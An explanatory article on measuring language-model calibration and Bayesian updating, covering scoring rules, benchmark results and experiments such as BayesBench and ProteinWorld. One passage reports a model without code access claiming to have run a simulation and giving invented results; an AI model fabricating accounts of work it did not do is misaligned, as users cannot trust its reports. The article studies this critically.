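The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.222 and the model that always says 0.69 scores 0.214.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual credence. If the credence is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

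q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so stating the actual credence minimizes the expected score. With a credence of 0.75, stating 0.9 raises the expected score from 0.1875 to 0.21. If the penalty were instead the unsquared distance between p and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.375 by stating 0.75 and only 0.25 by stating 1. ECE isn't proper either, since a forecaster can avoid a penalty while stating the average of its credences every time instead of the credences themselves. Properness also makes a rule usable as a reward in training.

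The log score, another proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing mistakes made near certainty more heavily. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence gets a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.3 under the log score. At 0.99 the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 1 they are 1 and infinity. Language models often state 100%, so experimenters using the log score must cap the probabilities first, and the choice of cap can determine the ranking.

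The Brier score splits into three parts, which explain why the uninformative model did better:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy. It measures how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, and does not depend on the stated probabilities.

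| Same 100 answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.0135 | 0.0054 | 0.2220 | 0.662 |
| Always states 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.619 |
| States 0.75 or 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.2085 | 0.607 |

The first model loses 0.0135 through overconfidence and gains back only 0.0054 by distinguishing between its answers. Anyone with a record of its past answers can correct the overconfidence by reading each 0.9 as 0.75, which gives the last row of the table and the best score. No such correction helps the model that always gives 0.69, because its confidence contains no information about individual answers.

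### The hard-easy effect

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues preregistered an analysis plan and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Five models had a reasoning mode, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and six were chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All 11 are well behind the models in use in late 2026. For most sets, the prompts asked for some reasoning, then an answer and a probability.

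On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident mainly on hard tests, and most were underconfident on easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got 45% of logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, right and stated 71% confidence. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it got 99% right and stated 83% confidence. A test that is hard for one model can be easy for another. o3 got 97% of the same logic puzzles right and stated 82% confidence.

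Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Some of it can come from the way researchers score confidence. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so sorting tests by accuracy and then comparing their overconfidence uses accuracy twice. If a perfectly calibrated model states 0.7 on every question and takes many 20-question tests, it will by luck score 55% on some and 85% on others. The tests with 55% scores will look hard and show 15 points of overconfidence, while those with 85% scores will look easy and show 15 points of underconfidence.

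Random error in the stated confidence has a similar effect, even when the researcher knows the true difficulty. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.8 chance on the rest, but a quarter of the time it states the wrong one of these two numbers. Its average confidence is then 0.65 on the harder questions, which is too high, and 0.75 on the easier ones, which is too low. Over all questions it has no bias. Michael and colleagues regard such regression to the mean as the simplest explanation of the effect in people, citing 1994 work by Ido Erev and others. The ends of the scale also limit how far off the average confidence can be in one direction. If a model gets 97% right on a science quiz, its average confidence can be at most 3 points too high, but it can be far more than 3 points too low.

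Chance can't explain most of the differences between tests in this study. Even the smallest test, the logic set, has 86 questions, which puts the standard error of a model's accuracy at about 5 points, against a gap of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the tests differ in much more than difficulty, and comparing them was not part of the preregistered plan. One of the tests on which models were most overconfident asked them to rate answers written in advance, about half of them deliberately false, which the prompt presented as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%. This result shows a failure to notice errors and is little evidence about the effect of difficulty.

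Better evidence comes from LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues built to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so luck doesn't affect the score. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year window, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year window, when it was 92%.

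Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means that difficulty makes no difference to overconfidence, and a slope of 1 means roughly that the model states the same confidence whatever the difficulty. The chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1, and the reasoning models averaged 0.17. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, since an automated judge found strong signs of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost none and still had a slope of 0.18. The width of the window is visible in the question, so a chat model that barely reacts to it has a fault that scoring artefacts don't explain. Artefacts could account for much of the smaller effect in the reasoning models.

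An overall figure such as "9 points overconfident" therefore depends heavily on which tests it includes. With more SAT questions and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have looked better calibrated or even underconfident.

### Figures for recent models

The choice of questions matters most for the most widely quoted figures, which come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Selecting questions that models got wrong guarantees that those models will look overconfident. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared distance from the diagonal. For the 100-answer example, it would be 12 points instead of 9. When the exam came out in early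 2025, the models tested had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. GPT-5 later reached 50, and by May 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had 38, Claude Opus 4.7 had 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 51. Rising accuracy alone would lower these errors, but models with similar accuracy can still have very different errors. Two models on the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% and calibration errors of 20 and 51.

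Mistakes in the answer key inflate the figures too, because a model that is right and confident then counts as wrong and confident. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam and corrected 1,143 questions. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on those where the question or the official answer changed. On all text questions, its error fell from 45 to 36 and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 40 to 32, so faulty items accounted for about a fifth of the original error. The true share may be a little lower, because the reviewers used models' answers as supporting evidence when deciding on corrections.

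Models look much better calibrated on questions that weren't chosen because models fail them. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-choice questions about mathematics, physical scenes, exact words in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They ran each model three times. One human volunteer answered the questions with internet access and a minute for each. The last column of the table gives the Brier score that each model and the volunteer would have got by always stating their overall accuracy as their confidence.

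| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
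| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, which mixes up two things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini owes more of its score to being right more often. Opus improves on the constant forecast by 0.079 and Gemini by only 0.040, so Opus's confidence carries more information about which answers to trust. The human volunteer, with the lowest accuracy of the three, improves on it by 0.103. The study's own baseline of 0.1875, the score for random guesses at 25%, is easy to beat. A model with Gemini's accuracy would beat it by saying 0.827 every time. Flash-Lite's confidence is worse than useless on this measure until someone recalibrates it.

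The newest models with detailed figures are Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, both now superseded. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave them tools and folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 83% right. Fable 5 stated at least 90% on 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and got 95% of those right. It got only 65% right where it stated 80% to 89%, both with the relevant documents alone and with irrelevant ones added. The test is small, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the real overconfidence is lower than these figures suggest. Still, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence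 barely varied, much like that of the model that always says 0.69, while Fable 5 stated lower confidence on answers that were more often wrong.

Models also give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast quantities. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about events after their training data ended, requesting ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the true value 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4.

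### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering could improve or worsen a model's calibration. The model may find a mistake and become less confident, or it may build a long case for a wrong answer and become more confident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes a model's text more internally consistent, and that the model reports higher confidence only because of that consistency.

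In LifeEval, the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for models with a reasoning mode and 0.48 for chat models, but these are different models with different training. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause. It followed models of about 32 billion parameters through their reasoning and found that calibration improved as they went on. Forcing them to continue past the point where they would have stopped did not reliably improve calibration further.

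Changing the effort setting within one model is a cleaner test. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort and was no better at high effort. Its accuracy and ECE barely changed, so most of the improvement came from better separation between its confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong ones. On the forecasting questions, Qin and Andriushchenko found that going from low to high effort raised the share of true values inside the 90% ranges from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant effect of effort when it pooled its reasoning models. The models gave somewhat wider ranges at higher effort, but their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the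 time, depending on the model and setting.

Other studies found that more reasoning harmed calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that going from low to high reasoning raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But this analysis covers only questions that the model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence. The analysis also excludes questions on which extra reasoning corrected a mistake. The result shows that more reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, but not whether it worsens calibration overall.

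That objection does not apply to *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026), which compared confidence before and after a model worked on a question. Calibration was often better afterwards, but on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472. The probability that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so the model's confidence became less informative as well as too high.

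Comparing long and short answers from the same setting is less useful, because models write more on harder questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that accuracy and confidence were both lower on questions with longer reasoning. Past 10,000 tokens, calibration got modestly worse in small models but not in DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence fell enough to prevent this.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report the most negative result. They asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and larger reasoning budgets consistently made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models matched the experts' rating 48.7% of the time, while models that could search reached 89.3%. The comparison is uneven because a search may turn up the experts' rating itself. But the experts' confidence is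 a fact to look up, and longer reasoning cannot supply it. Together, the studies favour a moderate amount of reasoning over little or none, but give no good reason to expect better calibration from the highest settings.

### What a pooled score hides

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose that in the 100-answer example 32 of the answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 24. The model would be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, with an ECE of 0.17. Putting all the answers in one bin would hide both errors, because the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.77, which gives an ECE of 0.01. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE, because each holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 0.8, its accuracy on them will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average by chance. On a test of 200 questions in ten bins, such as ConfidenceBench, the difference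 between an ECE of 0.067 and one of 0.086 means little. The Brier score needs no bins, although splitting it into its components usually does.

Brier scores are hard to compare across tests of different difficulty. A model that gets 97% of answers right and always states 97% confidence scores 0.029, while one that gets 60% right and always states 60% scores 0.24, although neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, and even then it helps to subtract the score each model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy.

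Two models with the same average calibration error can also have different errors at a given confidence level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12. A developer who plans to accept top-confidence answers without review needs to know the error at that level.

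Calibration errors on different subjects can cancel completely when the answers are pooled. If a model states 0.8 on 50 science questions and gets 48 right, then states 0.8 on 50 logic questions and gets 32 right, it is right on 80 of 100 and its pooled ECE is 0. Someone who uses it only for logic will find it 16 points overconfident. Stating 0.96 for science and 0.64 for logic would have lowered its Brier score from 0.160 to 0.134, but a reliability diagram of the pooled answers would not show this. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting results, calibration varies in a similar way with the size of the quantity. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' 90% ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time. For values above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' less than 50%. Users don't know the true value in advance, but they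 usually know its rough size and can use that to judge whether to trust the range less than the model's average suggests.

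## Revising a probability when the correct revision can be calculated

To test whether a model revises its credence by the right amount, an experimenter can build a small artificial world with a chosen prior and likelihoods. The experimenter then reveals the evidence piece by piece and asks for the model's credence after each piece. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior at every step, so a single run can show where the model went wrong. The Brier score and similar measures don't show whether any one revision was the right size.

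### Bookbags and poker chips

Psychologists developed this method to study people. In the early 1960s, Ward Edwards's laboratory at the University of Michigan gave people a task with four hypotheses, 12 possible observations and a display of all 48 likelihoods. The participants ended up far less certain than the evidence justified. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes how the team then looked for the simplest task of this kind and chose bookbags filled with red and blue poker chips.

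Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, putting each one back. Every red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and every blue chip divides them by the same amount. After 8 red and 4 blue chips, the blue chips cancel four of the red, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The correct probability is 0.97. Most people say about 0.7, which would be right after a single red chip.

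*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) calls this under-updating conservatism and reports three experiments on what affects it. Neither changing the prior nor adding more data made a difference. The shortfall was smaller when each piece of evidence was weaker. People came closest to Bayes' theorem when they estimated odds on a logarithmic scale, so part of the effect came from the way they had to answer. Edwards also found that people usually revised too far when the evidence was almost worthless. In an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale that Edwards cites, people supplied their own likelihoods and still under-updated.

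A wrong answer after a single piece of evidence can't show which part of the calculation failed. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* makes this point about people, who often give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence. In the outage example, the prior was 0.30, the log error had a likelihood ratio of 4, and the correct posterior was 0.63. An assistant that says 0.50 may have treated the ratio as 2.3, or it may have used the right ratio with a prior of 0.20. The memory climb, with its ratio of 3, helps distinguish these errors. The assistant will move to 0.75 if it started from the wrong prior but updates correctly, and only to 0.66 if it shrinks the logarithm of every likelihood ratio in the same proportion.

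To measure how far a model revises its estimate, a test must also ask for a probability, and preferably a series of them. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gives language models a version of the task with two bingo cages and asks them only to name a cage. In one example, a die gives cage A a 30% chance, and six draws lower that to 23%. Cage B is more likely both before and after the draws, so a model that ignored them would still pick B and be right.

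### Measuring the distance from the exact posterior

Researchers commonly use two measures of how far a model's credences q are from the exact posterior p. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0, when the two agree, to 1, when they share no possibility. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is how much worse a forecaster should expect its log score to be if it states q instead of p. The table applies both measures to an assistant that has seen the log error and should now give a probability of 0.63 that the release is faulty.

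| Stated credence | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.37 | infinite |

The first two assistants are about equally far off by total variation distance, but the overconfident one has twice the KL divergence because it has nearly ruled out a possibility that is still open. Filbry and colleagues chose KL divergence because it penalizes this error heavily, and a scientist who discards a true hypothesis too early does more harm than one who keeps a false hypothesis too long. They raise any credence below one in a million to that level to keep the divergence finite.

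### Conversations with a hidden cause

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted the bookbag task to conversations in which evidence arrives one message at a time. They tested seven open-weight models without reasoning: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They read the token probabilities of the answer letters, rotating the letters to cancel position bias.

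In the first of four environments, the model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the exact credence that the next flip will be heads is

(1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

The exact credence in heads is the share of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Three heads in four flips give 0.67, and 75 heads in 100 give 0.745. The models usually revised their credences in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1 when the exact credence was far from both.

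The over-updating may come from the prompt, which told the model to predict the next flip and reply only A or B. If a coin has come up heads 75 times in 100, the best prediction for each flip is heads, so a model that puts 0.99 on the letter for heads may be giving its best guess rather than estimating that the coin lands heads 99% of the time. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the form of the question. The error also varied with how the flips were grouped. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it averaged 0.26 with one flip per message and 0.15 with ten, although the prompt included the running totals in both cases.

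The second environment separates inferring a hidden cause from predicting with it. The model reads 50 film ratings by one user, who belongs to one of four types, and predicts that user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues built the types from real ratings and replaced the films' titles with labels, so knowledge of cinema was no help. The correct prediction averages over the types:

P(rating | history) = Σ P(type | history) × P(rating | type)

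The table gives the average total variation distance from the exact answer for each of the two steps.

| Model | User's type | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The larger models were better at working out the user's type but worse at predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring a hidden cause and using it. Adding the most likely type to the question reduced the error in the average predicted rating for some models. This supports their interpretation, but the gains were modest and uneven.

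Overly sharp predictions probably explain much of the second column. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that puts all its probability on three stars, the most likely rating, is at a distance of 0.6 from the correct probabilities. A model that gives each rating 0.2, without using any information, is at a distance of only 0.2. The smallest model's good result may therefore reflect vague predictions rather than skill. The models also could not have matched the exact calculation, because it used the full spread of ratings and they were given only each type's average rating for a film.

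The other two environments use ordinary language and have no exact posterior. For social judgement, Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. The model received the facts either in stages or in conversation with a second model playing the poster. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they received the facts in conversation. This raised their error when readers had blamed the poster and lowered it when they hadn't, so average error changed little for most models. Larger models mostly corrected the bias as evidence came in, while smaller ones tended to keep it.

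The poster's manner had no clear effect on the final verdict, but it did affect the replies. When posters blamed themselves with good reason, models argued against the blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% when posters were neutral or defensive.

In a medical triage task, a simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis, and the model must choose one of four urgency levels. The best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation, yet their error on urgency hardly changed from turn to turn. Telling models which style they had just inferred helped several of the mid-sized and large ones. When patients described their symptoms accurately, the larger models recognized nearly all emergencies, but models also classified 54% to 95% of the merely urgent cases as emergencies.

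That may be poor judgement or caution, since missing an emergency does more harm than a false alarm. A question that asks for a single level can't distinguish between the two. *BayesBench* therefore gives good evidence that these models detect hidden structure and that their answers depend on how the evidence arrives, but weaker evidence that larger models believe too strongly.

### How much evidence a credence stands for

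Two reasoners who assign the same probability can be right to revise it by different amounts. The coin formula gives 0.5 after one head in two flips and also after 20 heads in 40, but another head raises the first probability to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues measure this resistance to revision, which they call the weight of a belief, in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). They give a model some evidence, add new flips and calculate how many new flips the original evidence is worth. For an exact reasoner, evidence from 64 flips is worth 64 new flips, whether it is a record of each flip or a sentence stating how many were heads.

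Nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, were tested without reasoning. They gave a written-out record of 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 flips, and a summary of the same flips the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to the correct weight of 64 than the smallest.

These differences are hard to see until new evidence arrives. Suppose 48 of the 64 flips were heads, so the correct credence is 0.74, and the next 16 flips include only 4 heads. The credence should fall to 0.65. A model that weights those 64 flips as if there were only 20 starts at 0.73 and falls to 0.53. One that weights them as if there were 151 starts at 0.75 and falls only to 0.70.

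The layout of the text mattered here as well. Three models' predictions for the next flip changed when the 16 new flips were on their own line, but barely changed when they continued the same line as the record. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the models estimate how much evidence they have from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. So an agent that replaces a long log with a short summary to save space may keep its current credence but respond differently to the next piece of evidence. No fixed correction would help, because some models give the summary too much weight and others too little.

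Reasoning mostly removed the problem. When allowed to reason, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 flips a weight of 58 to 67 in either form, although a model that miscounted answered from the wrong total. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

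### Reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning most directly, by switching it on and off in Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. They ran two older models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4, only without reasoning. Their invented protein task, ProteinWorld, resembles a proposal Edwards made in 1965. Edwards thought it almost impossible to find the correct probabilities in real settings, and suggested building an artificial world with known probabilities and training people to become experts in it. A language model doesn't need this training, because the prompt can describe the whole artificial world.

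In the simple version, each protein has measurable attributes that follow bell curves, and each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In one example, four proteins are equally likely and an experiment returns −1.47 for an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index. Two of the proteins almost never produce such a value. Of the other two, Xylocorein's bell curve has a height of 0.354 at that value and Nebulase's has a height of 0.012. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is therefore about 29, and the exact posterior probability of Xylocorein is 0.967.

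Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the two correctly and ruled out the right proteins, but its answer implies a likelihood ratio of 1.8. This is similar to people's answer of 0.7 about the bookbag, where the correct odds were also about 30 to 1. With reasoning, the model wrote out the formula, calculated each height and gave the correct answer, 0.967. It then rechecked the answer at length, as all the models did, sometimes for thousands of tokens.

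Across 40 runs in full-sized worlds, models with reasoning stayed very close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors came from arithmetic slips or from running out of tokens before finishing. Without reasoning, the errors were large after only a few experiments. Filbry and colleagues also compared each model with an exact Bayesian agent that gathered its own evidence. In both ProteinWorld and the animal game of 20 Questions, the exact agent's final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points higher than that of every model without reasoning. Part of this gap came from worse evidence. A program chose each question or experiment for its expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty) under the model's current credences, so inaccurate credences led to less informative choices. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched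 the exact agent in ProteinWorld.

In the animal game, a model's overall judgement of how well each animal fits can be checked only against the model's own likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues asked for these likelihoods one at a time, multiplied them, and compared the product with the overall judgement. Dale's experiment applied the same test to people. With reasoning, all three models became much more consistent, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

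This comparison is less controlled than the one in ProteinWorld because the elicitation method also changed. Filbry and colleagues read token probabilities from models without reasoning and asked those with reasoning to state a number. The multiplication also assumes that answers are independent for a given animal. If a model gives a 0.6 chance that the saiga antelope migrates, and two questions about migration are both answered yes, the saiga's fit should be near 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.36 because it counts the same uncertainty twice. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from models correctly accounting for related answers.

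*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measures how well players update on evidence separately from how well they choose it. Players choose among four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to name the odd one out. A red light on the first press raises the probability that the pressed button is the odd one out from 0.25 to 0.375, and a green light lowers it to about 0.06. Guiomar and colleagues measure the loss from bad inference by comparing a player's success with what an exact reasoner would achieve from the same presses. In eight models, more reasoning cut this loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but cut the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models at high effort drew conclusions from their evidence at least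 as well as the 46 human players did.

Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version of ProteinWorld. No formula gives the likelihood in this version, because the attributes depend on one another and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random cases for each protein and averages how well they fit the result. Filbry and colleagues gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows its answers in one example and the distances calculated from them.

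| | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | – | 1.1 | 4.9 | below 0.01 |

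With reasoning only, the model set up the problem correctly and concluded that it needed a simulation. It had no means of running one, but it described doing so and reported results. The provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full text might differ, but the reported numbers are far from anything a real simulation would have produced. A user would find this error hard to notice because the model describes the right method and gives a precise answer.

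When Filbry and colleagues told the model not to simulate, it reasoned from the average values of the attributes and gave two proteins a probability of zero, although their correct combined probability was 0.42. This answer is better than the one from the invented simulation by total variation distance, but much worse by KL divergence. KL divergence is the more useful measure in a longer investigation because Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so no later experiment can raise a probability of zero.

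With code, the model wrote a correct program, drew a million samples per protein and came very close to the right answer. It matched the exact agent across all the hard worlds. Not every model without code invents simulations. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run any and went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model by late 2026. It is still good practice to give a model a tool for calculations it can't do in writing, and to check that the model used it.

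### Letting a program do the updating

If people judge single pieces of evidence reasonably well but combine them badly, a machine can do the combining. In 1965, Edwards proposed such a system for military command centres. Experts would estimate how probable each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, and a computer would combine their estimates using Bayes' theorem.

Recent systems, such as BED-LLM (Choudhury et al., 2026), divide the work in the same way between a language model and an ordinary program. When BED-LLM plays 20 Questions, the model suggests animals and questions and estimates how likely a "yes" is for each animal and question separately. The program removes animals that don't fit the answers, treats the rest as equally likely and works out which question to ask.

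Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to do the whole procedure itself. With all three reasoning models they tested, the prompt did as well as the rebuilt system, and sometimes better. They conclude that systems like BED-LLM may no longer be necessary for updating.

This conclusion is broader than the evidence for it, which comes from one game. The experiments measured how often the model found the animal, and it can do that without accurate credences along the way. BED-LLM also treats all surviving animals as equally likely, which puts it at a disadvantage. The experiments provide little evidence about how much computation is needed. A program can apply Bayes' rule to a thousand pieces of evidence with very little computation, while the reasoning models used thousands of tokens rechecking one simple update. Still, the result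 shows that combining the evidence is no longer the weak point it was for Edwards's subjects, at least when a reasoning model has likelihoods to work with.

ProteinWorld supplies all those likelihoods in the prompt, but few real tasks do. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that tries to apply Bayes' rule to real forecasting questions. The probability of reading a particular news story if a treaty is going to be signed is unknown, so the system asks a language model how typical the story would be if the treaty were going to be signed and if it were not, and uses the scores in place of likelihoods. It also has to account for earlier stories, because a second report of the same event adds little. One correction raises each likelihood to a power below 1, so that with a power of one half, a likelihood ratio of 4 counts as 2. The remaining arithmetic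 is simple, but errors in the scores carry over into the posterior, and they can't be measured because the true ratio is unknown.

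## Checking revisions for consistency when the correct answer is unknown

Researchers can't calculate the correct posterior without the true likelihoods, but they can still check whether a model's revisions are consistent with each other. Coherence rules apply to the credences a model holds at one moment, and similar rules apply to the credences it holds one after another.

### The average of future credences

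Before the outage assistant opens the logs, its credence that the release is at fault is 0.30. It should expect to find the error with probability 0.38, because 38 of every 100 outages show it. Its credence will then rise to 0.63. If the error is missing, its credence will fall to 0.10, because only 6 of the 62 outages without the error come from a release. Weighted by how likely each is, the two must average to the present credence, a rule that Yamin and colleagues checked on medical cases:

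0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30

A reasoner can expect evidence to change its credence, but the changes it expects should average out to zero. Suppose the assistant's credence that the release is at fault is 0.30, and that it would rise to 0.63 if the assistant found the error in the logs but fall only to 0.20 if it didn't. Its expected credence after reading the logs is then 0.36, which is higher than its current credence. Either 0.30 is too low, or the assistant gives too little weight to not finding the error.

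The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general form of this rule in 1984, the reflection principle:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

A reasoner's credence in A, conditional on its later credence in A being r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the rule for the outage assistant.

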